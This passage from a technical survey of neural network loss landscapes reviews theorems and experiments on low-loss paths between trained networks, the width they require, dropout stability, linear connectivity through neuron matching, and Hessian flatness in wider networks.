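Wide networks must contain such neighbours, because that many directions cannot all be far apart. With two inputs, the directions lie on a circle, so some pair among 100 neurons is at most 3.6 degrees apart, and among 200 neurons at most 1.8 degrees. With more inputs, the directions lie on a higher-dimensional sphere, and it takes many more neurons to guarantee a pair this close.

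For width $m$ and $n$ inputs, Freeman and Bruna conclude that the rise above $\lambda$ is at most of order $m^{-1/n}$. Their printed proof does not quite establish this rate. The exponent in its bound on the loss added by merging can be arbitrarily close to $1/n$ but not equal to it, and the proof shows that the reference network's loss approaches its limit, but not how quickly.

### Faster rates

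Baturin proves rates for a similar network, again with one hidden ReLU layer, one output, incoming vectors of length at most 1 and a penalty on the outgoing weights. The neurons have no constant terms. The theorem requires a loss that is convex in the output and whose slope stays below a fixed limit. Two-class cross-entropy meets both conditions, but squared error, which Freeman and Bruna used, does not, because its slope grows with the error.

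Let $b_m(\lambda)$ be the rise above $\lambda$ that the worst pair of networks in the sublevel set requires. Let $e(m)$ be the lowest loss possible at width $m$, penalty included, and $e_\infty$ its limit as the width grows. For two or more inputs, Baturin proves that

$$b_m(\lambda)=O\big(m^{-1/(n-1)}\big)\quad\text{for a fixed }\lambda>e_\infty,$$

$$b_m(\lambda_m)=O\big(m^{-1/(n+1)}\big)\quad\text{for any bounded sequence }\lambda_m\ge e(m).$$

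The fixed-level rate has $n-1$ where the older one has $n$ because directions in $n$ dimensions form a surface with only $n-1$ dimensions (a circle when $n=2$). To use this, Baturin first lengthens every working neuron's incoming vector to 1 and shrinks its outgoing weight by the same factor, which preserves the function without raising the penalty. Baturin also uses an idle neuron to rearrange the reference neurons, as in the XOR example, so that they are in the same positions at the end of the paths from A and B.

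Near the optimum the rate is slower because the reference network has to be nearly optimal too, so it must grow with $m$. Baturin bounds its loss with a sampling argument. Take a very wide network that is nearly optimal and draw $l$ of its neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to the size of their outgoing weights. As in an opinion poll, the error of the sample is of order $l^{-1/2}$. The total rise is then at most of order

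$$l^{-1/2}+\Big(\frac{l}{m}\Big)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The terms balance when $l$ is about $m^{2/(n+1)}$, and both are then of order $m^{-1/(n+1)}$.

With a single input, $b_m$ is exactly zero at width 4 and above. There are only two directions, positive and negative, so any such network can merge its neurons into two without changing its function. Two more neurons are enough to hold the reference network.

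In higher dimensions the rates become useless very quickly. The table shows how many times wider a network must be to halve each bound.

| Inputs | Bound of order $m^{-1/n}$ | Bound of order $m^{-1/(n-1)}$ | Bound of order $m^{-1/(n+1)}$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 2,048 |
| 784 | $2^{784}$ | $2^{783}$ | $2^{785}$ |

With four inputs, halving the fixed-level bound takes 8 times the width. For digit images with 784 pixels, halving the older bound takes $2^{784}$ times the width, or about $10^{236}$, and the improvement to $2^{783}$ makes no practical difference. These bounds are for the worst case, where the neurons are spread as evenly as possible over all directions. Baturin notes that the rate could be better if the working neurons occupy a set of lower dimension, but a proof would need this to hold for every solution in the sublevel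 set. The bounds also get weaker as the penalty gets smaller, because the penalty limits the size of the outgoing weights.

### Why the experiment does not confirm the rate

In Baturin's experiment, described earlier, the best curved paths barely rose above the ceiling at widths of 16 and above, while the straight lines rose far above it. The networks had one, two or four inputs, and each data set had 384 points.

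Baturin does not fit a power law to these results because the gaps do not decline gradually. At width 8, some pairs with two or four inputs had large gaps. At width 16, the gaps were either exactly zero or about 0.00001, the numerical tolerance of the path search. A fitted exponent would mostly reflect the drop between these two widths.

The networks also needed little merging. From width 32 up, every trained network already had at least four idle neurons, probably because the penalty pushes outgoing weights to zero. The low paths therefore show that spare neurons help, as in the XOR example, but they don't test how the loss added by merging falls with width.

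To test merging, Baturin split the working neurons into slightly different copies until none was idle, then merged enough of them to free four neurons. With four inputs, the typical spread of the merged directions fell from 0.236 at width 16 to 0.109 at width 128, close to the halving that the fixed-level exponent implies. With two inputs, it fell about 4,000-fold, far more than the eightfold drop the exponent implies. These numbers depend on how Baturin made the copies, and Baturin does not treat them as evidence for the rate.

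The results were weaker with cross-entropy. When the ceiling was the same at all widths, the best path found rose up to 0.007 above it, or 5% of the ceiling. When the ceiling was lowered along with the losses that training reached, the rise was as large as 0.10, or 80% of the ceiling, in a network with 64 neurons. All these values are upper bounds, so that rise may be a real barrier or the search may have missed a lower path.

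### Widths at which the barrier is exactly zero

With a finite training set, a wide enough network can have a path barrier of exactly zero, however many inputs the network has. Nguyen showed in 2019 that every sublevel set of the training loss is connected if the first hidden layer has $2N$ neurons, where $N$ is the number of training examples. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the required width to $N+1$.

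The proof again uses a spare neuron. Each neuron in the first layer produces a list of $N$ numbers, one for each training example. At most $N$ such lists can be linearly independent, so among $N+1$ neurons at least one list is a weighted sum of the others. We can therefore add scaled copies of that neuron's outgoing weights to those of the other neurons and set its own to zero, without changing any output on the training data. The proof then uses this spare neuron to change A's incoming weights into B's, one neuron at a time and at constant loss.

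In a two-layer network, only the outgoing weights still differ at this point. The loss is convex in them, so a straight line completes the path. For deeper networks, Nguyen applies an earlier result, that sublevel sets are connected when the inputs are linearly independent, to the outputs of the first layer. This requires the later layers to get steadily narrower, and the activation function to always increase or always decrease and be able to take any value. ReLU does not qualify because it replaces negative numbers with zero, but leaky ReLU does because it multiplies them by a small positive constant instead.

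Nguyen also shows that $N$ neurons can be too few, using the same determinant argument as in the two-neuron example. Suppose a two-layer network with at most $N$ hidden neurons can fit the data, and the data include as many examples with linearly independent targets as there are hidden neurons. At every perfect solution, the square matrix of the hidden neurons' outputs on those examples must be invertible. Swapping two neurons reverses the sign of its determinant, so any path between the original and swapped networks must leave the set of perfect solutions. But the condition on the targets requires at least as many outputs as hidden neurons, so the counterexample doesn't apply to a classifier with, for example, ten outputs and fifty hidden neurons.

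These theorems require larger widths than are normally used in practice. In the digit experiment from the first section, with 4,000 images, a width of about 50 was enough to fit the training data, but Nguyen's theorem requires 4,001. With so many neurons, a network can produce any outputs at each layer. According to *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021), earlier proofs depend on this ability, and layers can be much narrower than $N$ if the goal is to connect only the solutions that training finds.

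*On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (Li, Ding and Sun, 2018) proves a weaker guarantee, that a fully connected network has no bad basins if its last hidden layer has at least $N$ neurons. A bad basin is a region surrounded by higher loss that contains no global minimum. The other layers can have any width, and the activation can be any continuous function, including ReLU. The loss must be convex in the network's output, and at least one input coordinate must have a different value for every training example.

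If the $N$ neurons produce linearly independent lists of outputs, the network can fit any targets by changing only its outgoing weights, and the loss falls steadily as it does so. If the lists are not independent, Li and colleagues show that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can reach a point from which the loss falls all the way to a global minimum. Bad flat plateaus can still exist, because leaving them may require this small change. For any $N$ distinct single-number inputs, they also construct targets and a network with $N-1$ hidden neurons that has a bad strict local minimum.

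If a network's loss landscape has no bad basins, there is a way down from almost anywhere, but barriers may still separate equally good solutions at the bottom. Nguyen's counterexample shows that a network of width $N$ can have no bad basins and still have disconnected global minima.

Li and colleagues describe their assumption as close to practice because ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and the widest layer of a VGG network has 3 million neurons. But the 3 million figure counts a separate neuron for every position in the image. Neurons in the same channel share weights, whereas the theorem is about fully connected layers, in which each neuron has its own weights.

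The number of examples matters only because it limits how many linearly independent functions single hidden neurons can compute on the data. *Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) calls the number of such functions the upper intrinsic dimension. A spurious valley is a connected part of a sublevel set that contains no global minimum. The paper proves that a two-layer network with a convex loss has no spurious valleys if its width is at least the upper intrinsic dimension.

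For $N$ training examples, the intrinsic dimension is at most $N$. It can be much smaller if the activation function is a polynomial. If each neuron squares its input, a network with 4 inputs needs 10 neurons and one with 784 inputs needs 307,720, however much data there is. For other activation functions, including ReLU, the dimension is infinite when the data are continuous. Venturi and colleagues prove that in this infinite-dimensional case, for most activation functions in practical use, some data distributions produce spurious valleys at any width.

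They also show that these bad cases matter less for networks with random starting weights. With activation functions like ReLU, such a network can very probably avoid the spurious valleys until its loss is close to the global minimum. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$, and the exponent does not get worse as the number of inputs grows. This rate is far better than those for paths between two arbitrary solutions, but it applies to paths that descend from random starting weights.

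Many of these proofs also rely on moves that are free only if the loss does not penalise the weights involved. Under ordinary weight decay, even changing the incoming weights of an idle neuron changes the loss. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) treats penalised two-layer networks by rewriting their training as a convex problem:

$$\min_{u_i,v_i\in\mathcal K_i}\;L\Big(\sum_i D_iX(u_i-v_i),\,y\Big)+\beta\sum_i\big(\|u_i\|+\|v_i\|\big).$$

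Here $X$ holds the training inputs and $y$ the targets. Each $D_i$ records one possible set of training examples that activate a ReLU neuron, and $\mathcal K_i$ contains the weights that produce this activation pattern. The vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ stand for neurons with positive and negative outgoing weights, and $\beta$ is the penalty strength.

The best solutions of a convex problem form a convex set, so every point on the straight line between two of them is also a best solution. Turning such a point back into a network requires a neuron for every nonzero $u_i$ or $v_i$. If two solutions each use ten neurons for different patterns, the points between them need twenty. Extra width again helps because it lets a network contain parts of both solutions.

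### Paths that training cannot follow

These theorems show that low paths exist, but gradient descent may be unable to follow them. For example, it would not carry out the seven-step swap in the table, because the loss is constant along that path. *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino, 2024) describes a stronger restriction that can keep training from reaching a global minimum.

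They study two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In a network with one output, let neuron $k$ have incoming weights $w_k$ and outgoing weight $a_k$. Throughout training, the quantity

$$c_k=\|w_k\|^2-a_k^2$$

stays at its starting value. This follows from the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons described in the first section. Since rescaling a neuron does not change the loss, the gradient has no component in that direction, which gives

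$$w_k\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=a_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k}.$$

The rates at which $\|w_k\|^2$ and $a_k^2$ change are therefore equal, and their difference is constant.

If $c_k$ is negative, then $a_k^2=\|w_k\|^2-c_k$ is always positive, so the outgoing weight $a_k$ cannot change sign. Such a neuron also cannot become idle, which it would have to do to swap roles as in the XOR example. With ten such neurons, the weights that satisfy the conservation laws form $2^{10}=1,024$ separate pieces, one for each combination of signs. Many pieces differ only in the order of the neurons, and Nurisso and colleagues show that 11 remain after accounting for reordering and rescaling.

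One experiment demonstrated the effect with two hidden neurons and the target function $-(x_1+x_2)$, for inputs between 0 and 1. Fitting this function requires at least one negative outgoing weight. When both neurons started with a positive outgoing weight and $c_k=-0.1$, neither weight could change sign and the network fitted the target poorly. When one neuron started with $c_k=0.1$ instead, its outgoing weight became negative and the network learned the function. Training used ordinary gradient descent with small steps, which changed the values of $c_k$ by less than 1%.

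A second experiment used networks with two to nine hidden neurons, trained to classify breast cancer data. The average test loss was lower when more neurons had a positive $c_k$. It depended on the number of such neurons rather than their share of the network.

This obstacle is unlikely in wide networks with the usual starting weights. Under Kaiming initialisation, for example, a neuron's squared incoming weights add up to about 2 on average, while its squared outgoing weight averages 2 divided by the width. At width 100 that average is 0.02, so if there are also many inputs, $c_k$ is almost certain to be positive. This effect of width comes from the starting weights, whereas the path theorems rely on spare neurons.

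The restriction also disappears when the network has more than one input and more than one output, because the weights that satisfy the conservation laws then form a single connected piece. Larger steps, random batches, weight decay and optimisers such as Adam all break the conservation laws, so in ordinary training a neuron may be able to change sign even if it could not under gradient flow. In deeper networks, each weight between two hidden layers belongs to two neurons, so the conserved quantities are no longer independent and Nurisso and colleagues' count of separate pieces does not apply.

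## What is proved about the solutions that training finds?

The bounds in the previous section weaken quickly in high dimension because they cover worst cases that training may never produce. Theorems about trained networks can use properties that those networks share. For curved paths, this gives bounds that depend far less on the number of inputs, but for straight lines the bounds still get much worse as inputs are added. In this section, $h$ is the width, $d$ is the number of inputs and $N$ is the number of training examples.

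The previous section's example of disconnected global minima comes from Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*. For a two-layer ReLU network of any width, they construct a data set on which the network's global minima are disconnected, even though two hidden neurons are enough to fit the data perfectly.

### Networks that work with half their neurons

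Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore look only at solutions that don't need all their neurons. They call a solution $\varepsilon$-dropout stable if one can switch off at least half the neurons in each hidden layer, multiply the outputs of the others by a constant, and raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon$. This only has to work for one choice of neurons. In deeper networks, it must also work when one switches off neurons only in the later layers. The name comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, but networks trained without it can also have the property.

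They prove that the path barrier between any two such solutions is at most $\varepsilon$. The bound holds for either the training loss or the expected loss on new data, as long as the loss is convex in the network's output.

In a two-layer network, the path can have as few as five straight pieces. Suppose network A works with only the first half of its hidden neurons, and network B with only the second half. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the incoming weights of A's two halves and $a_1$ and $a_2$ their outgoing weights, and let $V_1,V_2,b_1,b_2$ be the corresponding weights of B. The constants $r$ and $s$ rescale the halves that remain.

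| Step | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Loss during the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | $(W_1,W_2)$ | $(a_1,a_2)$ | |
| Switch off A's second half | $(W_1,W_2)$ | $(ra_1,0)$ | At most A's loss plus $\varepsilon$ |
| Load B's second half into the idle neurons | $(W_1,V_2)$ | $(ra_1,0)$ | Constant |
| Switch from A's half to B's | $(W_1,V_2)$ | $(0,sb_2)$ | At most the higher loss of the two halves |
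| Load B's first half into the idle neurons | $(V_1,V_2)$ | $(0,sb_2)$ | Constant |
| Switch B's first half on | $(V_1,V_2)$ | $(b_1,b_2)$ | At most B's loss plus $\varepsilon$ |

As in Freeman and Bruna's proof, the loss is convex on the pieces where only the outgoing weights move. If A and B have losses of 0.10 and 0.12, and their halves have losses of 0.13 and 0.14, the loss along the path never exceeds 0.14, so the barrier is at most 0.02. When the two useful halves overlap, the path needs a few more moves, at constant loss, to rearrange the neurons.

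The bound is exact for the two-neuron toy network from the first section. If that network keeps only one neuron, it can fit only one of its two inputs, and its loss rises by ½. The loss along the best path between networks A and B also rises by ½.

In a deeper network, the loss is convex only in the last layer's weights, so the proof cannot switch off half the neurons in every layer in one straight move. It starts at the last hidden layer and works backwards, using the idle neurons in later layers to hold a temporary copy of the thinned network. The number of straight pieces in the path grows in proportion to the depth.

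A stricter property, noise stability, gives a bound with an explicit width. In a noise-stable network, a small random disturbance in one layer has little effect on the layers after it. Kuditipudi and colleagues measure this with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\beta\,c\,q^{3/2}\,\max_x\|f(x)\|}{\sqrt{h_{\min}}\;\min_i(\mu_i\,\mu_{i\to})},$$

where $q$ is the number of layers and $h_{\min}$ the width of the narrowest hidden layer. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and $c$ measures how much the ReLU shrinks a signal. The "cushions" $\mu_i$ and $\mu_{i\to}$ are large when real signals pass through layer $i$ and the later layers without losing much strength. Apart from logarithmic factors, the path barrier in training loss is then at most $\varepsilon$, and ten pieces are enough at any depth.

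If the other quantities stay the same, quadrupling the width halves this bound and quadrupling the depth multiplies it by eight. The theorem doesn't show that those quantities stay the same as a network widens, so they have to be measured in the trained network.

The bound improves further if a narrow network with low loss exists, because the path then needs to switch off only enough neurons to make room for it. As the trained network widens, those neurons become a smaller share of the total, and the bound falls roughly in proportion to $1/h$ instead of $1/\sqrt h$. But the path passes through the narrow network, so the highest loss along it is at least that network's loss.

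In experiments, Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small convolutional networks with 32 filters per layer were fairly dropout stable on MNIST, even though they were trained without dropout. For each network, the researchers tried 20 random selections of neurons and kept the best. They also connected two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The training loss stayed fairly low along the constructed path but reached 2.34 on the straight line between the networks, which is about the loss of guessing among ten classes.

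### Neurons as samples from a distribution

These results assume that the solutions are stable. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, prove that stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one or a few examples, makes wide networks dropout stable. Their two-layer network averages the contributions of its neurons:

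$$\hat y(x)=\frac1h\sum_{i=1}^{h}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x).$$

A single neuron contributes only a fraction $1/h$ of the output, and during training the other neurons affect it only through the output of the whole network. When the network is very wide and the steps are small, that output follows almost the same course in every run, regardless of any one neuron's weights. So if the neurons' starting weights are independent samples from a distribution, the neurons remain close to independent samples throughout training, although the distribution itself changes. This is called the mean-field picture, a term from physics, where each particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

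The network's output is then like the result of an opinion poll, and removing half the neurons is like polling half as many people. If the neurons' contributions at some input have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 neurons is typically within about 0.01 of its limit, and the average over 5,000 within about 0.014. These errors don't depend on the number of inputs, and the average can be accurate even if no two neurons are alike. Freeman and Bruna's proof, by contrast, needs neurons that point in nearly the same direction, which are rare in high dimension.

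For two runs of training, Shevchenko and Mondelli prove that with probability at least $1-e^{-z^2}$, the path barrier in expected squared loss is at most

$$Ke^{KT^3}\left[\frac{\sqrt{\log h}+z}{\sqrt h}+\sqrt{\alpha}\,\big(\sqrt{d+\log h}+z\big)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $T$ is the step size times the number of steps in the longer run, and $K$ depends on the data distribution, the activation function and the starting distribution. The path has seven pieces. The two runs can use different samples of data, different starting distributions and different numbers of steps.

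Halving the first term takes a little more than four times the width, whatever the input dimension $d$. The second term does depend on $d$, and is small only if the step size is well below $1/(d+\log h)$. For a fixed $T$, smaller steps mean more steps, and the theorem assumes a new example at every step. Higher-dimensional inputs therefore require more training data, but only in proportion to $d$.

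This bound can't be used to estimate a practical width because of the constant in front. If $K$ were 1, increasing $T$ from 1 to 2 would multiply the factor $e^{KT^3}$ by about 1,100. The dependence on training time was mild in the experiments, so the proof probably overstates it.

A second theorem covers networks with at least four layers, but only when the first and last layers stay at their random starting weights. The width term is of order $\sqrt{(d+\log h)/h}$, so it is small only when the width $h$ is well above the number of inputs $d$. Depth enters through a constant whose size the theorem doesn't give.

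Shevchenko and Mondelli tested these predictions on ReLU networks, training every layer. The change in test loss after removing half the neurons fell with width roughly as a power law. At a width of 3,200, removing half the neurons raised test error on MNIST from under 2% to about 3%. At 12,800, the increase was 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on MNIST but 3.6 percentage points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, whose inputs were features from a pretrained VGG-16. To keep $T$ fixed, they reduced the step size and increased the number of passes through the data in proportion to width, which is not how people usually train wide networks.

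They also connected two networks of width 3,200 whose initial weights came from differently shaped distributions. Test error stayed roughly constant along the path, although the trained weights were still distributed so differently that no reordering could turn one network into the other. A low curved path can therefore connect two solutions that aren't reordered copies of each other.

### Retraining what remains

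Dropout stability is too strict to explain the low-loss paths between many ordinary networks. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, by Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli, replaces it with a weaker condition. After removing some neurons, one can train new weights in the layers that follow, instead of only rescaling the neurons that remain.

For each layer, one keeps at least half its neurons and trains a new, smaller network to predict the targets from their outputs. This network must fit into the neurons switched off in later layers. Along the path, the weights of these idle neurons change to those of the new network, and the output then switches to that network. The loss along the path is at most the highest loss among these retrained networks and the two original solutions, plus an arbitrarily small amount. This bounds the path barrier in either training loss or expected loss.

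The barrier then depends on whether a small network can memorise the training set. A network with two hidden layers is known to be able to fit $N$ examples with about $\sqrt N$ neurons in each layer, because the number of weights between the layers is the product of their widths. So it is enough for the last two hidden layers to have a width of order $\sqrt N$, provided that different examples produce sufficiently different trained features and the last hidden layer can still support a low loss after some of its neurons are removed.

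For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and ten outputs, the exact condition requires about 2,900 neurons in each of these two layers if half the neurons in the last one can be removed. Nguyen's theorem for all solutions requires 50,001 neurons in the first hidden layer. Each hidden layer needs only twice as many neurons as there are classes if flat boundaries separate the classes in the raw inputs and in every layer's features, and if the features remain separable after one neuron per class is removed.

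The experiments used ordinary training without dropout. In networks with two hidden layers, the retrained versions had almost zero training loss at widths of about 200 and above on MNIST, and 500 and above on CIFAR-10. The networks became dropout stable at a width of about 2,000 on MNIST, but were still far from it at 3,000 on CIFAR-10. In deeper networks, including VGG-11, removing neurons from the first few layers harmed performance most. Between two fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the training loss was close to zero along the path that used retraining, but high along the path that relied on dropout stability.

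The mean-field theorem doesn't explain low-loss paths at these ordinary widths, because the networks are not yet dropout stable. The weaker condition holds there, but nobody has proved that training produces the features it requires. Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli leave this as an open question.

### Straight lines need a partner for every neuron

On the straight line between two networks, A and B, each neuron of A blends with one particular neuron of B. Each neuron therefore needs a partner with similar incoming weights, and similar averages across the two sets of neurons are no longer enough. The outgoing weights can differ, because two partners with the same incoming weights produce the same signal, and blending their outgoing weights then blends their contributions exactly.

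Entezari and colleagues support their conjecture with a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks with random, untrained weights. For inputs of a fixed length, they prove that with high probability some order of B's neurons gives

$$\big|f_{\text{blend}}(x)-\alpha f_A(x)-(1-\alpha)f_B(x)\big|=\tilde O\big(h^{-1/(2d+4)}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the share of A in the blend and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The theorem bounds the change in output along the aligned straight line, not a barrier in loss. Halving the bound takes 256 times the width with two inputs and about 17 million times with ten.

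*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (Ferbach et al., 2023) improves this rate and extends the argument to trained two-layer networks. Optimal transport is the study of how to move one distribution onto another while minimizing the total distance moved. For two sets of $h$ neurons, it gives the pairing with the smallest average distance, and weight matching searches for the same pairing.

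If both sets are large samples from the same distribution, most neurons in one have a close partner in the other. If the region that contains the weights is divided into small boxes, each box holds about the same share of both samples, so most neurons have a partner in their own box or nearby. Larger samples allow smaller boxes, but the number of small boxes needed to fill the region grows quickly with the dimension $d$. If a cube with sides of length 1 is divided into $h$ equal boxes, one per neuron, each box has sides of length $h^{-1/d}$. With a million neurons, this length is 0.001 in two dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.98 in 784, so in 784 dimensions the partners can be almost as far apart as unrelated neurons.

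In the mean-field picture, two runs that start from the same distribution and train for the same time end with neurons that are close to independent samples from one distribution. Ferbach and colleagues conclude that the aligned linear barrier in expected squared loss is very probably below any given tolerance if the networks are wide enough and the steps small enough. The pairing error shrinks like $h^{-1/s}$ for any $s>d$. The theorem assumes bounded data and a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid.

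For deep networks, they assume that the weights of different neurons in a layer are independent. This holds before training, but they don't prove it for trained deep networks. The inputs to each layer are the outputs of the one before, so the required width is exponential in the previous layer's required width:

$$\tilde m_\ell\approx\left(\frac1\varepsilon\right)^{\tilde m_{\ell-1}}.$$

With five inputs and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the first hidden layer needs 32 neurons, the second about 4 billion and the third 2 to the power of 4 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no reordering of the neurons can align the signals of such a layer much better, but it doesn't prove that the loss barrier is high.

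Much smaller widths are enough if the weights vary in only a few directions. If the incoming weights for 784 inputs lie close to a five-dimensional subspace, halving the pairing error takes about $2^5=32$ times the width instead of $2^{784}$ times. This holds until the partners are so close that the small differences outside the subspace matter. In deep networks, Ferbach and colleagues also remove the exponential growth from layer to layer, but only by assuming that errors don't concentrate in the directions the next layer amplifies most.

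They tested the role of dimension in networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on MNIST at different learning rates. They estimated the dimension of a covariance matrix $S$ as $\operatorname{tr}(S)^2/\operatorname{tr}(S^2)$, which equals $k$ if the variation is equally large in $k$ directions and zero in the others. Networks with a lower estimated dimension generally had lower aligned linear barriers in test loss. The relation was less clear at the highest learning rate, and the results with the Adam optimiser were too unclear for them to report. Changing the learning rate also changes other properties of the solutions, so the experiment shows only a correlation between dimension and barriers.

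Dropout stability doesn't require the two halves of a network to pair up. The polling argument gives an error of about $1/\sqrt h$ in any dimension, so a network can become dropout stable at a far smaller width than the pairing bound suggests. Ferbach and colleagues suggest instead that networks become dropout stable at about the same width as matched networks become linearly connected, because pairing the two halves of a network also bounds the effect of removing one.

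### How the assumptions compare with practice

The last row of the table describes the deep networks in Entezari and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR.

| Result | Depth | Step size and number of steps | Data | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuditipudi and colleagues, path barrier | Any | Any, if the solutions are stable | Any | Half the neurons must be enough |
| Shevchenko and Mondelli, path barrier | Two layers, or four and more with two of them fixed | Very small steps, whose number grows with $d$ | New example at each step | Two layers: no dependence on $d$; deeper: well above $d$ |
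| *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, path barrier | Any | Any, if the features are good enough | Fixed training set | Order $\sqrt N$ in the last two hidden layers |
| Entezari and colleagues, aligned line | Two layers | No training | Inputs of fixed length | Exponential in $d$ |
| Ferbach and colleagues, aligned line, trained | Two layers | Very small steps, equal training time | New example at each step | Exponential in $d$ |
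| Ferbach and colleagues, aligned line, deep | Any | No training | Bounded average size | Exponential in the previous layer's required width |
| Networks in practice | 11 to 50 layers | Starting step size of 0.02, up to 1,000 passes | 50,000 images, reused in every pass | 16 to 256 channels |

The path theorems agree best with the curved, low-loss paths that Draxler and colleagues found. On CIFAR-10, the rise in test loss along these paths shrank with width about as much as a $1/\sqrt h$ rate predicts, but on CIFAR-100 it shrank less. These networks were convolutional, and only one of their layers was widened, so the agreement on CIFAR-10 may be a coincidence.

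In shallow networks, the plain linear barrier first rose with width and then fell. None of the theorems predicts this pattern. Their bounds shrink steadily once the networks are wide, and they give little information about networks that can barely fit their data.

The proofs only partly explain why measured linear barriers increase with depth. The noise-stability bound and the widths required for straight lines also increase with depth, but a larger upper bound doesn't mean a larger barrier. The bounds also leave out the correction for fading signals that removed most of the effect of depth in Jordan and colleagues' matched VGG networks.

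Ainsworth and colleagues found that matching left a barrier early in training and removed it only later. This is compatible with the theorems about random weights if the networks were too narrow for the theorems to apply. The theorems require enormous widths because random starting weights vary in every direction, and training may help by concentrating the weights in fewer directions.

Ito and colleagues could average very wide networks without matching their neurons. The pairing argument can't explain this, because without matching, each neuron is paired with a random one from the other network, and adding neurons doesn't make the two more similar. They instead attribute the result to the active neurons of the two networks overlapping less as width grows. The mean-field limit alone doesn't predict this falling overlap, because in that limit the share of active neurons is the same at every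 large width.

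## Are the minima of wider networks flatter?

Wider networks have more directions in which the loss hardly changes, but this follows almost automatically from having more weights. Whether the loss also rises less steeply in its steepest direction depends on the learning rate and on how the weights are scaled. In this section, "flatness" refers to the training loss unless stated otherwise.

Researchers use the term "flat minimum" in at least three ways. It can mean that most eigenvalues of the Hessian are near zero, that the largest eigenvalue is small, or that a large volume of weight space around the minimum has low loss. A minimum can be flat in one of these senses but not another. For example, if a network has a million weights and its Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 1,000 and the rest are zero, the minimum is flat in almost every direction but very sharp in ten.

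### Why most directions are flat

For a network with one output and $n$ training examples, the Hessian is a sum of two parts:

$$\nabla^2L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i'\,\nabla^2f_i.$$

Here $\nabla f_i$ holds the slopes of the output for example $i$ with respect to every weight, and $\ell_i'$ and $\ell_i''$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that output. Each term of the first sum has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so the whole sum has at most $n$. With squared loss, the second part vanishes when the network fits every example exactly. Sagun, Evci and colleagues argue in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) that it can usually be ignored late in training. When the second part is negligible, the Hessian of a network with $M$ weights has at least $M-n$ eigenvalues near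 zero, and widening the network increases $M$ but not $n$.

Far fewer than $n$ eigenvalues are large. Sagun and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart 2 to 50 clusters of random points, and the number of eigenvalues that were clearly larger than the rest matched the number of clusters. When they repeated the experiment with other settings, the count sometimes depended on the cutoff they chose between large and small.

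To test width directly, they then trained four networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden neurons on the same 1,000 images of digits, with the same step size and number of steps, and computed the exact Hessian of each. The large eigenvalues looked the same at every width. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2016) had already reported this pattern, in which the large eigenvalues stay where they are as a network grows and the others crowd more tightly around zero. In these experiments, widening made the minima flatter in the first sense but not in the second.

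However, *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) points out that these networks had only thousands of weights, while image classifiers of the time had tens or hundreds of millions. The paper says it is highly unclear whether the pattern carries over to networks that large. Some of the small networks' Hessian eigenvalues were also still slightly negative after long training, so these networks had not quite reached a minimum.

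More recent theory also suggests that the data largely determine the biggest eigenvalues. In *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026) derive the eigenvalues for linear networks of any width and depth, meaning networks with no ReLU or other nonlinear function. For classification with squared loss, they find that sharpness is directly related to the share of training examples in the largest class. Their predictions held up well in most of their experiments with more realistic networks.

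Sharpness can also have a lower limit that widening the network doesn't remove. If the last layer has a constant term for each of $K$ classes, raising one of these terms by $t$ raises the corresponding output by $t$ for every example. When the loss averages the squared errors over the $K$ outputs, the curvature in that direction is $2/K$. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the curvature in any direction, so it can't be below $2/K$, or 0.2 for ten classes. *Flatland* (2026) proves this limit and reports that training with very large steps can reach it. In the networks that reached it, at least one layer had more than 95% of its outputs at zero.

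### The same function can be sharp or flat

The single-neuron network from the first section has incoming weight $w$, outgoing weight $a$ and loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$. At any perfect solution, where $aw=1$, its Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}a^2&1\\1&w^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is $a^2w^2-1=0$, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sharpness given earlier, $a^2+w^2$. The eigenvector for the zero eigenvalue is tangent to the curve $aw=1$, along which the loss doesn't change. Rescaling the two weights can raise the sharpness without limit but can't lower it below 2, because $a^2+w^2\ge2aw=2$.

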